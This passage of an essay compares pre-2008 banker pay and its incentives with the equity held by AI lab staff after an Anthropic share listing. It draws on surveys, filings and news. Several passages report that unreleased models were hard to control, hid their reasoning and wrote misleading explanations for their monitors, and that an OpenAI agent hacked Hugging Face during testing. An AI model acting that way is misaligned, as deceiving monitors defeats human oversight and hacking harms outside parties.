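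Borrowers from listed banks were 1.4 percentage points more likely than those from other banks to fall at least 90 days behind on their loans between 2007 and 2010, when the average rate was about 13 percent. A gap remained after the researchers controlled for credit scores and other visible risks, so the listed banks seem to have taken risks that the standard measures missed.

Listed banks are usually bigger, but the result held when Falato and colleagues compared only banks of similar size. They cannot rule out other explanations, though. Listed banks can raise new money more easily after a loss, and their shareholders, who are more diversified, can better afford one.

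To get closer to the motive, they compared listed banks. They counted how often chief executives used short-term words such as "month" and "quarter" in earnings calls and annual reports before the boom, then subtracted the count of long-term words such as "year" and "long-term". At banks where this measure was one standard deviation higher, mortgage lending grew about 11 percentage points a year faster during the boom. Lending also grew more at banks whose chief executives sold their own shares more often.

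Counting words is a crude way to measure what someone cares about, and an executive who talks about the next quarter might also be more optimistic about house prices. But share sales are a very different measure, and they lead to the same conclusion. The comparison with private banks also gives the ownership argument some support. Private owners have limited liability and insured depositors too, so they can also leave part of a loss to others, but they find it harder to sell their shares, and they lent more carefully.

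The damage reached people who had no connection with these banks. Falato and colleagues compared counties where listed banks had a large share of the market before the boom (the 75th percentile) with counties where they had a small share (the 25th). Between 2007 and 2010, house prices fell about 3 percentage points more per year in the counties with the larger share, and employment fell half a percentage point more per year.

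*Managerial myopia and the mortgage meltdown* (Kolasinski and Yang, 2018) offers a more direct test. Fahlenbrach and Stulz had measured how much stock executives owned, whereas Kolasinski and Yang measured how soon chief executives' contracts let them sell their shares or exercise their options. Firms whose contracts allowed an earlier exit were more heavily exposed to subprime loans, were more likely to get into financial trouble, and paid more in fines and settlements for subprime fraud. Their shares also did worse in the crisis, after adjusting for risk. Kolasinski and Yang note that most earlier research had rejected short-termism as a cause of the crisis.

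Boards don't choose these terms at random. A board that lets its chief executive sell early may also be lax about lending, or may have hired someone who insisted on cashing out quickly. Still, Luo and Song found a similar pattern in different data. The link between chief executives' options and poor results in the crisis came entirely from options the executives could already exercise.

Short horizons may also have led banks to buy assets after their prices rose and sell them after they fell. Kolasinski and Yang, *When Myopic Managers Must Mark to Market*, finds that banks whose chief executives could cash out sooner were more prone to this behavior, called feedback trading. *CEO compensation and mortgage origination in the banking industry* cites research showing that the waiting periods on top bankers' shares and options became shorter between 1996 and 2007, which let them sell sooner.

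The best evidence that waiting periods change behavior comes from outside banking. A new accounting rule led many American companies to let executives exercise options earlier than scheduled, for reasons largely unrelated to the executives' own plans. Ladika and Sautner report that companies that brought forward more options then cut investment. For each standard deviation increase in options brought forward, the investment rate fell by about 41 percent of its previous average, or roughly $14 million at the median affected company. Investing too little, like the banks' excessive lending, raises this year's profits at the expense of later ones.

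### Owners who get the odds wrong

Even an executive who bears the whole loss and can never sell their shares will take the bet if they think the chance of loss is below 1 in 11. Before the crisis, many people in the business probably thought the chance was about that low. Cheng and colleagues, who studied bankers' own homes, conclude that mid-level securitization managers were largely unaware of the danger.

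Owning stock doesn't reliably correct this kind of mistake. It gives executives a reason to check estimates they doubt, but they see no need to check the ones they are sure of. In Bénabou's model of groupthink, a bigger stake in what colleagues do can even make the truth harder to accept. The share price is also slow to reflect the mistake, because a bank that makes a bad bet usually reports good profits for several years.

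### Shares that executives must keep

Bhagat and Bolton favor a proposal by Bhagat and Romano to pay bonuses only in shares and options that executives cannot sell or exercise until two to four years after they leave. An executive who wants to be wealthy in retirement would then have to consider whether today's profits will last.

The proposal's supporters acknowledge that executives would have too much of their wealth in one company, would lack cash, and might resign early so that they could sell their shares sooner. Bhagat and Bolton would therefore let them sell 5 to 15 percent of their holdings each year, up to $5 million to $10 million. They would also cap annual cash pay at $2 million, so that executives could not ask for more cash to make up for the restrictions. Executives could not hedge the shares, and would need the board's approval to bet against broader groups of stocks. All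 of this would be advice to boards rather than law.

The evidence for the proposal is indirect. Besides the studies of early selling, Bhagat and Bolton found that shareholders did better at banks whose chief executives had sold less stock. But that correlation could also arise because executives keep shares in banks that are doing well.

A long wait does not solve the problem of borrowed money. Suppose the bank in the example makes the same bet every year and pays out each gain as a dividend. On average it enjoys nine good years before the bad one, so shareholders who never sell still expect to come out ahead:

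(9 × 2) − 4 = 14

Creditors or taxpayers then lose 16. In practice, an executive with a fortune locked up in one bank might refuse the bet out of fear, even though it pays on average. Bhagat and Bolton see too much caution as a drawback and suggest adding options to encourage more risk. That makes sense for shareholders, but the caution is one of the proposal's main benefits for anyone who would have to pay for a failed bank.

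### Paying executives like creditors

A more direct way to counter the effect of borrowed money on executives' incentives is to make them share the creditors' losses. Suppose an executive holds 1 percent of the bank's shares and 1 percent of its debt. The executive gains 0.02 if the bet wins and loses 0.2 if it fails, which is the same ratio of gain to loss that the fully liable owner faces. Pensions and deferred pay that the bank still owes its executives, which economists call inside debt, work a little like this because executives may lose them in a bankruptcy.

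Luo and Song mention a study of bank performance in the crisis by Tung and Wang, who found that chief executives' stock and options no longer mattered once they accounted for inside debt. This suggests that earlier studies of bankers' incentives missed something important by looking only at shares and options.

Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro suggest tying executives' pay to the price of insurance against their bank's default. If the bank takes more risk, that price should rise and the executives should earn less. Bhagat and Bolton see merit in the idea. Its advantage is that it relies on the market's opinion of the bank rather than the executives'. But in 2005 most of the market shared the bankers' optimism, and traders who expect the government to rescue a bank's creditors will not charge much to insure them. An expected rescue also makes inside debt less effective at discouraging risk, unless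 the government makes executives bear losses that it spares other creditors.

### Britain shortens the wait

Banks can also hold back part of a bonus for several years (deferral) or demand back money they have already paid (clawback). The Squam Lake Report, by a group of financial economists, proposed that employees of the most important financial firms should forfeit deferred pay if the firm went bankrupt or needed extraordinary government help.

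Bhagat and Bolton object that the threat of losing some cash pay might not have mattered much to chief executives at the 14 institutions they studied, whose cash pay was only about half of what they made by trading their own shares. They also object that the penalty does nothing about large losses that stop short of bankruptcy or a bailout, and that executives would exploit any vagueness in its terms.

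Britain made banks defer senior bankers' bonuses, but has since loosened its rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone whose work materially affects a bank's risks. Some senior managers previously waited seven years, then up to another year before they could sell the shares they received. The changes took effect on 16 October 2025, and banks may also apply them to earlier bonuses they have not yet paid.

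The regulator defends four years by citing its analysis of recent cases, in which 70 percent of the bad outcomes of risk-taking came to light within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three.

A £1 million bonus shows what this means. Banks must now defer 40 percent of the first £660,000 and 60 percent of the rest:

(0.4 × 660,000) + (0.6 × 340,000) = £468,000

The bank can pay the deferred amount in four yearly installments of £117,000. After the third, only £117,000 of the original £1 million is still at risk, though more than half of the bad outcomes have yet to appear. Under the old rules, the bank had to defer £600,000, and managers with the longest deferral period received none of it until the third year. If the bank paid it in equal yearly installments from the third year to the seventh, £480,000 would still have been at risk after the third year's payment.

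Four years would also have been a little short for the mortgage boom. A banker awarded a bonus in early 2004 would have received all of it by early 2008, months before Lehman failed. The regulator's figure could also be optimistic, since an analysis of recent decisions cannot include damage that nobody has discovered yet.

The regulators reasonably reply that banks can still claw back bonuses after paying them, and that they expect banks to freeze payments to anyone under investigation. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) adds that shorter deferral should reverse a trend toward higher fixed salaries, which banks cannot easily cut after a bad decision. Britain also abolished its cap on bonuses in 2023, which makes it easier for banks to pay people in a form they can later reduce. Under the new rules, banks should also consider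 cutting the pay of responsible managers further up the chain, such as a trader's boss.

None of this evidence measures whether deferral makes bankers more careful. The 70 percent figure measures how fast banks discover bad decisions, which is useful for setting a penalty but is not evidence that the penalty prevents bad decisions.

### America's missing rule

In 2010 the US Congress gave six agencies until April 2011 to write joint rules or guidelines against incentive pay that encourages excessive risk at financial institutions. According to *Bank Regulation* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the agencies had still not finished in February 2025, partly because their leaders disagreed about whether to set broad principles or detailed requirements.

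The rules would cover institutions with at least $1 billion in assets (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Four of the agencies revived a 2016 proposal in 2024, but the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission did not join them. In March 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew its staff's authority to publish the proposal (FDIC, 2025). By September the government had moved the rule to its long-term agenda (*Reg Flex Agenda*, 2025).

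Regulators have kept their guidance on incentive pay, however. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the OCC, which supervises national banks, proposed in December to renew the guidance's paperwork requirements. PolicyRisk's *OCC Renews Guidance Collection on Fair Bank Incentive Compensation Policies* (2026) reported that large banks must keep written policies identifying the people and units involved in setting such pay, and that comments were open until March 2026.

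GAO compared three banks that failed in early 2023 with eight similar banks and found that all of them already had pay features meant to limit risk, in line with federal guidance. A median of 86 percent of executives' pay depended on performance at the failed banks, compared with 83 percent at the others. From January 2021 to March 2023, the failed banks' top executives received about $130 million in stock awards and disposed of about $214 million in stock. One of the failed banks paid bonuses on the day it failed.

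Eleven banks are too few to show that these features have no effect. But the failed banks' pay plans were not obviously worse than the others', so a regulator reading them would have struggled to tell which banks would fail. Executives at two of the failed banks sold about as much stock in early 2023 as they had a year earlier, so their sales give little sign that they expected the banks to fail.

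### Protection that works when executives are wrong

Funding a bank with more equity changes what the bet is worth to shareholders, which changing executives' pay cannot do. If the invented bank has 25 of equity instead of 4, shareholders bear the full loss of 20 and the bet is worth −0.2 to them. An executive who knows the odds and cares about shareholders now refuses it. Any equity above 18 makes the bet unprofitable for shareholders.

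An executive who believes that the chance of loss is 1 percent still takes the bet. But if it fails, the bank has 5 of equity left, and neither its creditors nor taxpayers lose anything. Capital rules, which set the minimum equity a bank must have, can therefore protect outsiders without anyone needing to know what the executives believed.

Bhagat and Bolton think their pay proposal also requires banks to hold more capital, because shares that have become nearly worthless no longer motivate managers to protect a bank's value. They would cut large banks' debt to around the 47 percent typical of other companies. That would be a very large change. Critics of such proposals argue that banks need to borrow heavily to do their job, but Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues dispute this.

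The Squam Lake Report also proposes a milder alternative, debt that turns into equity when a bank gets into trouble. This requires less equity at the start, but somebody must define "trouble" in advance, and Bhagat and Bolton worry that the trigger would create its own bad incentives.

Capital rules still depend on the judgment of regulators, who can share the industry's mistakes. Before 2008, the rules let banks hold less equity against securitized subprime loans than against more conventional assets, and those loans were among the investments that later did the most damage. Requiring the same minimum equity for all assets, however safe they look, avoids that error but gives banks a reason to choose riskier ones. The minimum also has to be large enough to cover the possible losses. If the invented bank with 25 of equity doubles its bet, it can lose 40, and creditors or taxpayers again have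 to cover the remaining 15.

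## What AI lab staff own, sell and expect

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission show in unusual detail what people at an AI lab own. Much less is public about what staff own at Google DeepMind or at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is still private.

Economists could study bankers through years of home purchases and share sales. Most people at Anthropic have only just become rich and cannot yet sell most of their shares. We know a good deal about what they own and say, but very little about what they choose to do with their money.

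### What they own

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, either as shares that people earn over several years or as options to buy shares at a set price. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports from the filings that Anthropic employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion units of other equity pay. At the offering price of $83 a share, these were worth, in billions of dollars:

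1.8 × (83 − 2.91) + 1.1 × 83 ≈ 235

*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a similar total of $232 billion for about 5,300 employees. That is an average of roughly $44 million each, but early employees own far more than recent ones. Cameron cites estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire, that up to 2,800 had more than $10 million, and that 600 early employees had more than $100 million. The total probably includes shares that staff have not yet earned and some that belong to people who have left, so the average for current staff is likely to be lower.

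The dollar gain from a 1 percent rise in the share price, which Fahlenbrach and Stulz calculated for bank chief executives, is also easy to estimate for Anthropic's staff. From the offering price, a 1 percent rise is $0.83 a share:

(2.9 billion × $0.83) ÷ 5,300 ≈ $454,000

In 2006, the median bank chief executive stood to gain $468,000 from a 1 percent rise in the bank's share price. Comparing this with the average for AI staff makes the staff's stakes look larger than they are, because a few very rich people pull up their average and a dollar bought more in 2006. An employee with $10 million of shares gains only about $100,000 from a 1 percent rise. That is still a lot to gain or lose on such a small move, and hundreds or thousands of engineers and researchers are in this position. The AI staff's shares fell from $97.17 at the first day's close to $87.64 two trading days later, which cost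 the average employee more than $5 million on paper.

Anthropic's seven founders together own about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Those shares were worth about $99 billion at the last private price. At $83 a share, they were worth $140 billion, an average of $20 billion per founder.

Anthropic has tried to give some power to people who do not own shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The trust can generally elect a majority of the board. On most other shareholder matters, the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a special share. Other employees get a class of stock that pays nothing and carries a vote on a few matters. The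 commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads these rules as allowing the founders and employees, who have billions of dollars at stake, to overrule the trust if they act together.

OpenAI's staff also hold large stakes, but the company has no daily share price. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's most recent valuation at $852 billion in June and mentioned talk that private demand for its shares had weakened. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet. Those shares are easy to sell, but their price also depends on search advertising, YouTube and cloud computing. Alphabet owns about 14 percent of Anthropic, so DeepMind's staff gain a little when Anthropic does well.

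### When they can sell

Anthropic's staff are much less free to sell their shares than bank chief executives were before the crisis. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that they could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. Someone with $10 million of shares could therefore sell about $1 million and had to keep the rest while its price changed.

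*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that most shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, until about mid-May 2027, though the restriction could end sooner if the company publishes its first-quarter results before then. It adds that the founders may have to wait a full year to sell most of their shares. Many employees also cannot give away the bulk of their shares before the spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

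So holding nearly all their shares doesn't show that Anthropic employees are confident in the company. The few sales on record are also hard to interpret. Some employees sold part of their holdings to private investors before the listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The October filing said that existing shareholders would sell alongside the company but left blank the number of shares the founders would sell.

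OpenAI's staff have had earlier chances to sell. In October 2025, Reuters reported that current and former employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Those sellers missed some of the later rise to $852 billion. People whose savings are mostly in one private company have good reason to sell some shares when they can, so the sales don't necessarily mean that the sellers were worried about OpenAI.

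The same will be true at Anthropic in 2027. Heavy selling in May would mainly show that people who had waited years to buy a house could finally afford one. A more informative test would compare colleagues with similar holdings, as the studies of banks did when they separated top executives from directors. It would be interesting if people who test models for dangerous behavior sold much more than people who design the company's website. But American law requires only directors, senior officers and very large shareholders to report their trades publicly, so outsiders will not see most safety researchers' trades.

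### Shares promised to charity

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a program for donating shares. The company matches longer-serving employees' pledges three to one and newer employees' pledges one to one. Canelakes cites a *TechCrunch* estimate that employees had pledged $23 billion of stock at $95 a share, and that the company would add about $53 billion. At that price, the employees' pledges equal between 8 and 9 percent of all staff equity pay.

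It would be natural to assume that people who pledge their shares care less about the share price. That is true of the money they would have spent on themselves. But suppose that a longer-serving employee has 100,000 shares and pledges half of them. The company adds 150,000. Each extra dollar on the share price now adds $50,000 to the employee's own wealth and $200,000 to their charitable gifts:

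50,000 + 150,000 = 200,000

Before the pledge, a one-dollar rise in the share price was worth $100,000 to the employee and nothing to charity. After it, an employee who wants to pay for malaria nets as much as they want a bigger house has more reason to hope the price goes up. The pledge makes greed a less plausible source of bias, but a generous person can also find it painful to believe that their company should stop selling its best product.

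Each founder has pledged 80 percent of their shares. The pledged shares are worth $112 billion in total at the offering price. Canelakes notes that the filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided who will get the money or when. If they fulfill the pledges, their remaining shares will be worth an average of about $4 billion each at that price. They will also keep their say in how the controlling share is voted, which, according to Sataua, requires each founder to keep only 2 percent of the ordinary voting shares they held at the listing.

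A pledge is weaker evidence about a person than a gift, because they give up nothing until they hand over the shares. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeated the founders' pledge in a January 2026 essay about AI's risks and said that extreme concentrations of wealth could "break society". He presented the pledge as a response to inequality, not to the possibility that Anthropic's models are dangerous, so we can learn little from it about how large he thinks that danger is.

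### Giving up shares in order to speak

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as AI became more powerful, and he refused to sign. He said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

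After Vox reported the terms of these agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares. Kokotajlo therefore kept the shares he had been willing to give up. But he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign, so his decision is some of the best evidence of what any AI insider believed.

It is still evidence about one person. The agreements also make it harder to know what everyone else thought, because a former employee who signed and then said nothing could have been satisfied with the company's safety work, or horrified by it but in need of the money. Public statements by people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 therefore don't reliably show how many of them were worried.

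### Savings and houses

Some people say they have changed their personal plans because of what they expect from AI. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI's dangers, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he did not save for retirement because he did not expect the world to be around by then. Soares does not work at an AI company, though, and journalists are more likely to interview people who make unusual decisions like this than colleagues who pay into their pensions every month.

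The study of bankers' homes suggests a better method. Researchers could take a list of lab employees from before the listing and use property records to compare them with people who became rich equally fast at other technology companies, preferably ones unrelated to AI. The speed matters because thousands of Anthropic employees will soon have millions of dollars to spend, and many of them will presumably buy houses. Retirement contributions might be more revealing, since someone who expects either catastrophe or enormous abundance has less reason to make them, but those records are private.

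### What staff expect AI to be able to do

Staff beliefs about AI's capability, commercial value and danger need separate evidence, because one doesn't determine the others. An engineer could expect AI to make great discoveries but think that competition will wipe out the profits and that the technology is safe. Another could expect the same discoveries and think they will make Anthropic rich and the world much more dangerous. The evidence is best for beliefs about capability.

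*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) compares Anthropic's staff with the American public, using surveys that the company published. In August 2026, 1,334 employees and 10,980 American adults answered mostly the same questions, according to a Korean summary of the full report (*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026).

| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
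| Think that AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 (public: workers only) | 5% | Over half |
| Average share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 (public: workers only) | 28% | 75% |
| Say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (public: those who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |

The researchers also used an economic model to turn people's answers into growth rates for the American economy in 2030. The median was 5.4 percent for the public and 17.1 percent for employees, a rate at which the economy would double in about four and a half years. These figures are the model's results, not people's own forecasts. The biggest reason for the gap is that staff expect AI to save much more time.

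Staff could be more optimistic because they own shares in the company, but there are simpler explanations. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do today, and both expected more unemployment if AI could do more of their own work. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups have had different experiences of AI, rather than holding different theories of the labor market. Programmers also do work that suits AI unusually well, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for a job at an AI lab.

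Events since the survey have made the staff's answer about discoveries look more accurate. By November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Staff who knew what the internal models could do had good reason to expect something on that scale. Their belief in rapid progress was profitable for them, but it also seems to have been correct.

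About a quarter of Anthropic's employees answered the survey (1,334 of the 5,300 who worked there at the end of September), and enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part. But even if the employees who didn't respond had answered in the same proportions as the public, about 52 percent of the staff would have expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public.

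### What they think the business is worth

Staff beliefs about commercial value are much harder to observe. Accepting shares as pay is some evidence of confidence, but an employee who thinks the shares are overpriced can also accept them and plan to sell. Outsiders can't tell confident employees from doubtful ones until the sale restrictions end.

The company itself has made an enormous bet on demand. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the amended filing of November 2026 that Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to computing, against $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue:

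895.4 ÷ (17.0 × 4) ≈ 13.2

Executives probably would not have agreed to this unless they expected revenue to grow very fast. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. This belief concerns both what AI will be able to do and how much money the company will make.

Outsiders disagree about whether the bet is a good one, for reasons that don't depend on whether the models are safe. Dina reported on the day of the listing that five analysts who recommended buying the stock expected it to reach about $116 on average. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford, told Cameron that Anthropic's valuation was based on the assumption that it would win at everything.

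### What they say about danger

Five days after the listing, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some appeared to hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

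Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought their executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. For example, the spokesperson said, Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Both spokespeople accepted much of the employees' description of the problem, but their replies do not show whether the companies would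 give up a very valuable release.

If the sources own shares, their warnings go against their financial interest, since a company that cannot release its best models is probably worth less. That makes the warnings more credible than reassurance from the same people would be. But an anonymous source risks much less than Kokotajlo was prepared to give up, and may have other motives, such as winning an argument with a manager. It is also unclear what share of staff "many employees" refers to. The more than two dozen sources, at two companies with thousands of staff, could speak for most of their colleagues or for a small minority, and worried people have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist.

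Senior figures have also expressed alarm in public. Mills reports that in September Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making AI systems behave as people intend, quoted Amodei's view that AI development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Limits that bind every company hurt each one less than stopping alone would, so someone with a strong wish to stay in the race could still support them. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic's filing, which he reads as committing the company to let in outside evaluators but making any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry.

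Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays the danger down "quite a lot". He writes that it mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and mostly treats controlling AI as an ordinary technical problem. A company preparing to sell shares has a financial reason to sound normal, but it also has a legal reason to disclose risks, because investors can sue over dangers it concealed. Rijo reports that Anthropic's amended filing in November added new text on AI safety. A document that lawyers write for investors is poor evidence of anyone's private beliefs, and this one contrasts fairly sharply with what employees told Axios the same month.

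### The missing measurement

To test whether equity changes how AI staff judge danger, a researcher would need to know both what each person owns and how risky they think the technology is. The Anthropic survey's main findings compare employees to the public, not employees with large stakes to those with small ones, and they concern capability and work more than catastrophe. Mills's sources talked about danger, but the article does not relate their views to their shareholdings. Neither the survey nor the article can show whether a person with $100 million of stock is less worried than a colleague with $1 million, let alone whether the stock is the reason.

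Anthropic could fairly easily investigate whether its employees' stakes affect how dangerous they think AI is, since it knows what they own and has already surveyed a quarter of them. It could compare people it hired for similar jobs just before and just after a jump in its valuation. Both groups would see the same models and hear the same arguments at work, but the earlier group would have received options at a much lower price and would now be far richer. If the earlier group consistently gave lower estimates of the danger, that would be a strong sign that the money had affected their judgment. Simply comparing employees with large and small stakes would mislead, because the people with the biggest stakes joined first and may have done so for unusual reasons.

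The listing is also a chance to test whether employees' estimates of the danger change as they turn shares into cash, by asking the same people before and after they can sell. They would have to trust that their answers were anonymous, because an employee who thinks the company should stop training models may not want to say so in a survey run by their employer.

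## Where the comparison between banks and AI labs holds and where it fails

Nobody has measured whether owning shares changes how AI staff judge danger, so the case for discounting their reassurances has to lean on the banks:

1. Insiders with large stakes in a product can be sincerely wrong about its dangers.
2. Colleagues with the same stake reinforce one another's error.
3. AI labs resemble the banks in the ways that made this possible.

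If all three premises hold, neither an insider's sincerity nor their equity is good evidence that an AI model is safe.

Other writers have compared AI with 2008 to make different points. Howell (2026), in *Time is running out for the AI house of cards*, likens AI companies to banks that claimed to be too big to fail. *After the AI Crash* (2026) is about a fall in AI investment that could drag down the whole economy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites bank supervisors as a precedent for outside evaluators of AI. The numbered argument is an inference from the bank studies and should not be attributed to any of these writers.

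### How much an insider's confidence should count

The evidence for the first premise is good. Many securitization agents bought second homes in 2005, and most bank chief executives kept their shares into 2008. But economists studied these people because their industry collapsed, and they have less reason to study insiders whose confidence turned out to be justified. The crisis therefore shows that insiders can be as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, but it can't show that confident insiders are usually wrong.

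Suppose, with invented numbers, that insiders would be confident about 90 percent of safe products and 80 percent of dangerous ones. For an observer who starts at even odds, their confidence raises the probability that the product is safe from 50 percent to 53 percent:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

An observer learns more from insiders' doubt. Insiders would doubt 10 percent of the safe products and 20 percent of the dangerous ones, so their doubt raises the probability of danger from 50 percent to 67 percent.

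That calculation assumes that insiders don't profit from sounding worried. Some commentators think AI companies do, because saying a product could end the world also makes it sound capable enough to do office work. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. This convincingly answers the charge that the companies invented the danger to sell their products, but it doesn't show that their leaders have estimated the danger correctly.

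The second premise has weaker support. Experiments show that a stake can bias one person's beliefs, but the idea that colleagues then make each other's bias worse comes mostly from Bénabou's model and some case studies. AI labs also produce a lot of open dissent. Howell reports that Jacob Croxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and that another former employee, Joe Benton, called this broadly accurate. Such dissent is evidence against a culture of total denial. But when a worried person resigns, the people who stay are a little more optimistic on average, as happens when doubters leave a bank.

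On the third premise, banks and AI labs do resemble each other. The average Anthropic employee gains about as much from a 1 percent rise in the share price as the median bank chief executive did in 2006. Both industries grew very fast, and competition discouraged caution in both. A bank that turned down subprime loans in 2005 lost the business to another bank, and a lab that delays a model can lose customers to another lab.

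In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". Replying in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race while it prepared to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

Outsiders also bear much of the harm in both industries. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), an OpenAI agent being tested in July 2026 hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face had no say over OpenAI's tests, just as taxpayers had no say over Lehman's mortgage desk.

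### Insiders who say the danger is grave

Unlike at the banks, unawareness of the risk can't be the main problem at companies whose leaders publish essays about losing control of AI. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, asks why people who think they might destroy the world keep building the technology that would do it.

One answer is that AI developers expect to manage the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a fair point, and it distinguishes AI developers from mortgage traders, who could do nothing about national house prices.

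It also means that when developers estimate the danger, they are partly estimating their own skill, and people resist bad news about their own ability, as they did in Eil and Rao's IQ experiment. An AI researcher might describe precisely what a rogue model could do and still be too sure that the safeguards will stop it, much as the Lehman analysts understood what a housing meltdown would do but thought it unlikely.

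Another answer is "better us than others". Amodei writes that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Suppose the world faces a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if a careful lab stays out of the race. If the lab joins and its example makes its rivals more careful, the risk might fall to 18 percent. If the extra competition speeds everyone up, the risk might rise to 22 percent. The lab should build only in the first case. But nobody can measure such a risk to within two points, and the staff get rich only if the lab builds. Motivated beliefs form easily in these conditions, although this one could still be true.

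Amodei defends the strategy by pointing to what it has cost. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes an exchange between him and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin had listed nine of Anthropic's actions that seemed to contradict its warnings, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and the end of its promise to slow down or stop, alone if necessary, when it could not show that the risk was under control. Amodei answered with a list of expensive steps, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for a California safety law. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but suspects that circumstances sometimes forced the company to take these steps.

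Those sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. They are much weaker evidence that the strategy makes the world safer, because leaders who sincerely but wrongly believed in it would have made the same sacrifices.

Insiders who build AI despite thinking it dangerous are less like the securitization agents than like the executive who sees a one-in-five chance of a crash and stays in. The comparison is still unfair to many of these insiders, because they believe they are reducing the loss, while the executive leaves it to other people.

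### What keeping shares reveals about a catastrophe

Fahlenbrach and Stulz's inference from unsold shares does not hold for an event that would make money worthless. This is a logical point, and the numbers that follow are invented.

An employee owns shares that would sell for $100 today and will be worth $120 if nothing goes wrong. The shares would become worthless after either a scandal that bankrupts the company but leaves the rest of the economy alone, or a catastrophe that kills everyone or at least leaves nothing to buy. Cash from selling them would keep its full value after the scandal but be worthless after the catastrophe. The table gives the average result of keeping or selling the shares, depending on how likely the employee thinks each disaster is.

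| Chance of the disaster | Scandal: keep | Scandal: sell | Catastrophe: keep | Catastrophe: sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $118.80 | $100 | $118.80 | $99 |
| 10% | $108 | $100 | $108 | $90 |
| 30% | $84 | $100 | $84 | $70 |
| 90% | $12 | $100 | $12 | $10 |

In the scandal case, an employee who cares only about the average result should sell if they think the chance of a scandal is above one in six, so keeping the shares implies that they think it is lower. In the catastrophe case, keeping the shares is better in every row. An employee who is 90 percent confident of a catastrophe and one who thinks the idea is silly will both keep their shares, so an outsider can't tell from that choice which of them expects a catastrophe.

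Many feared events lie somewhere between the two. If cash would keep a fraction k of its value after the disaster, keeping the shares is better whenever

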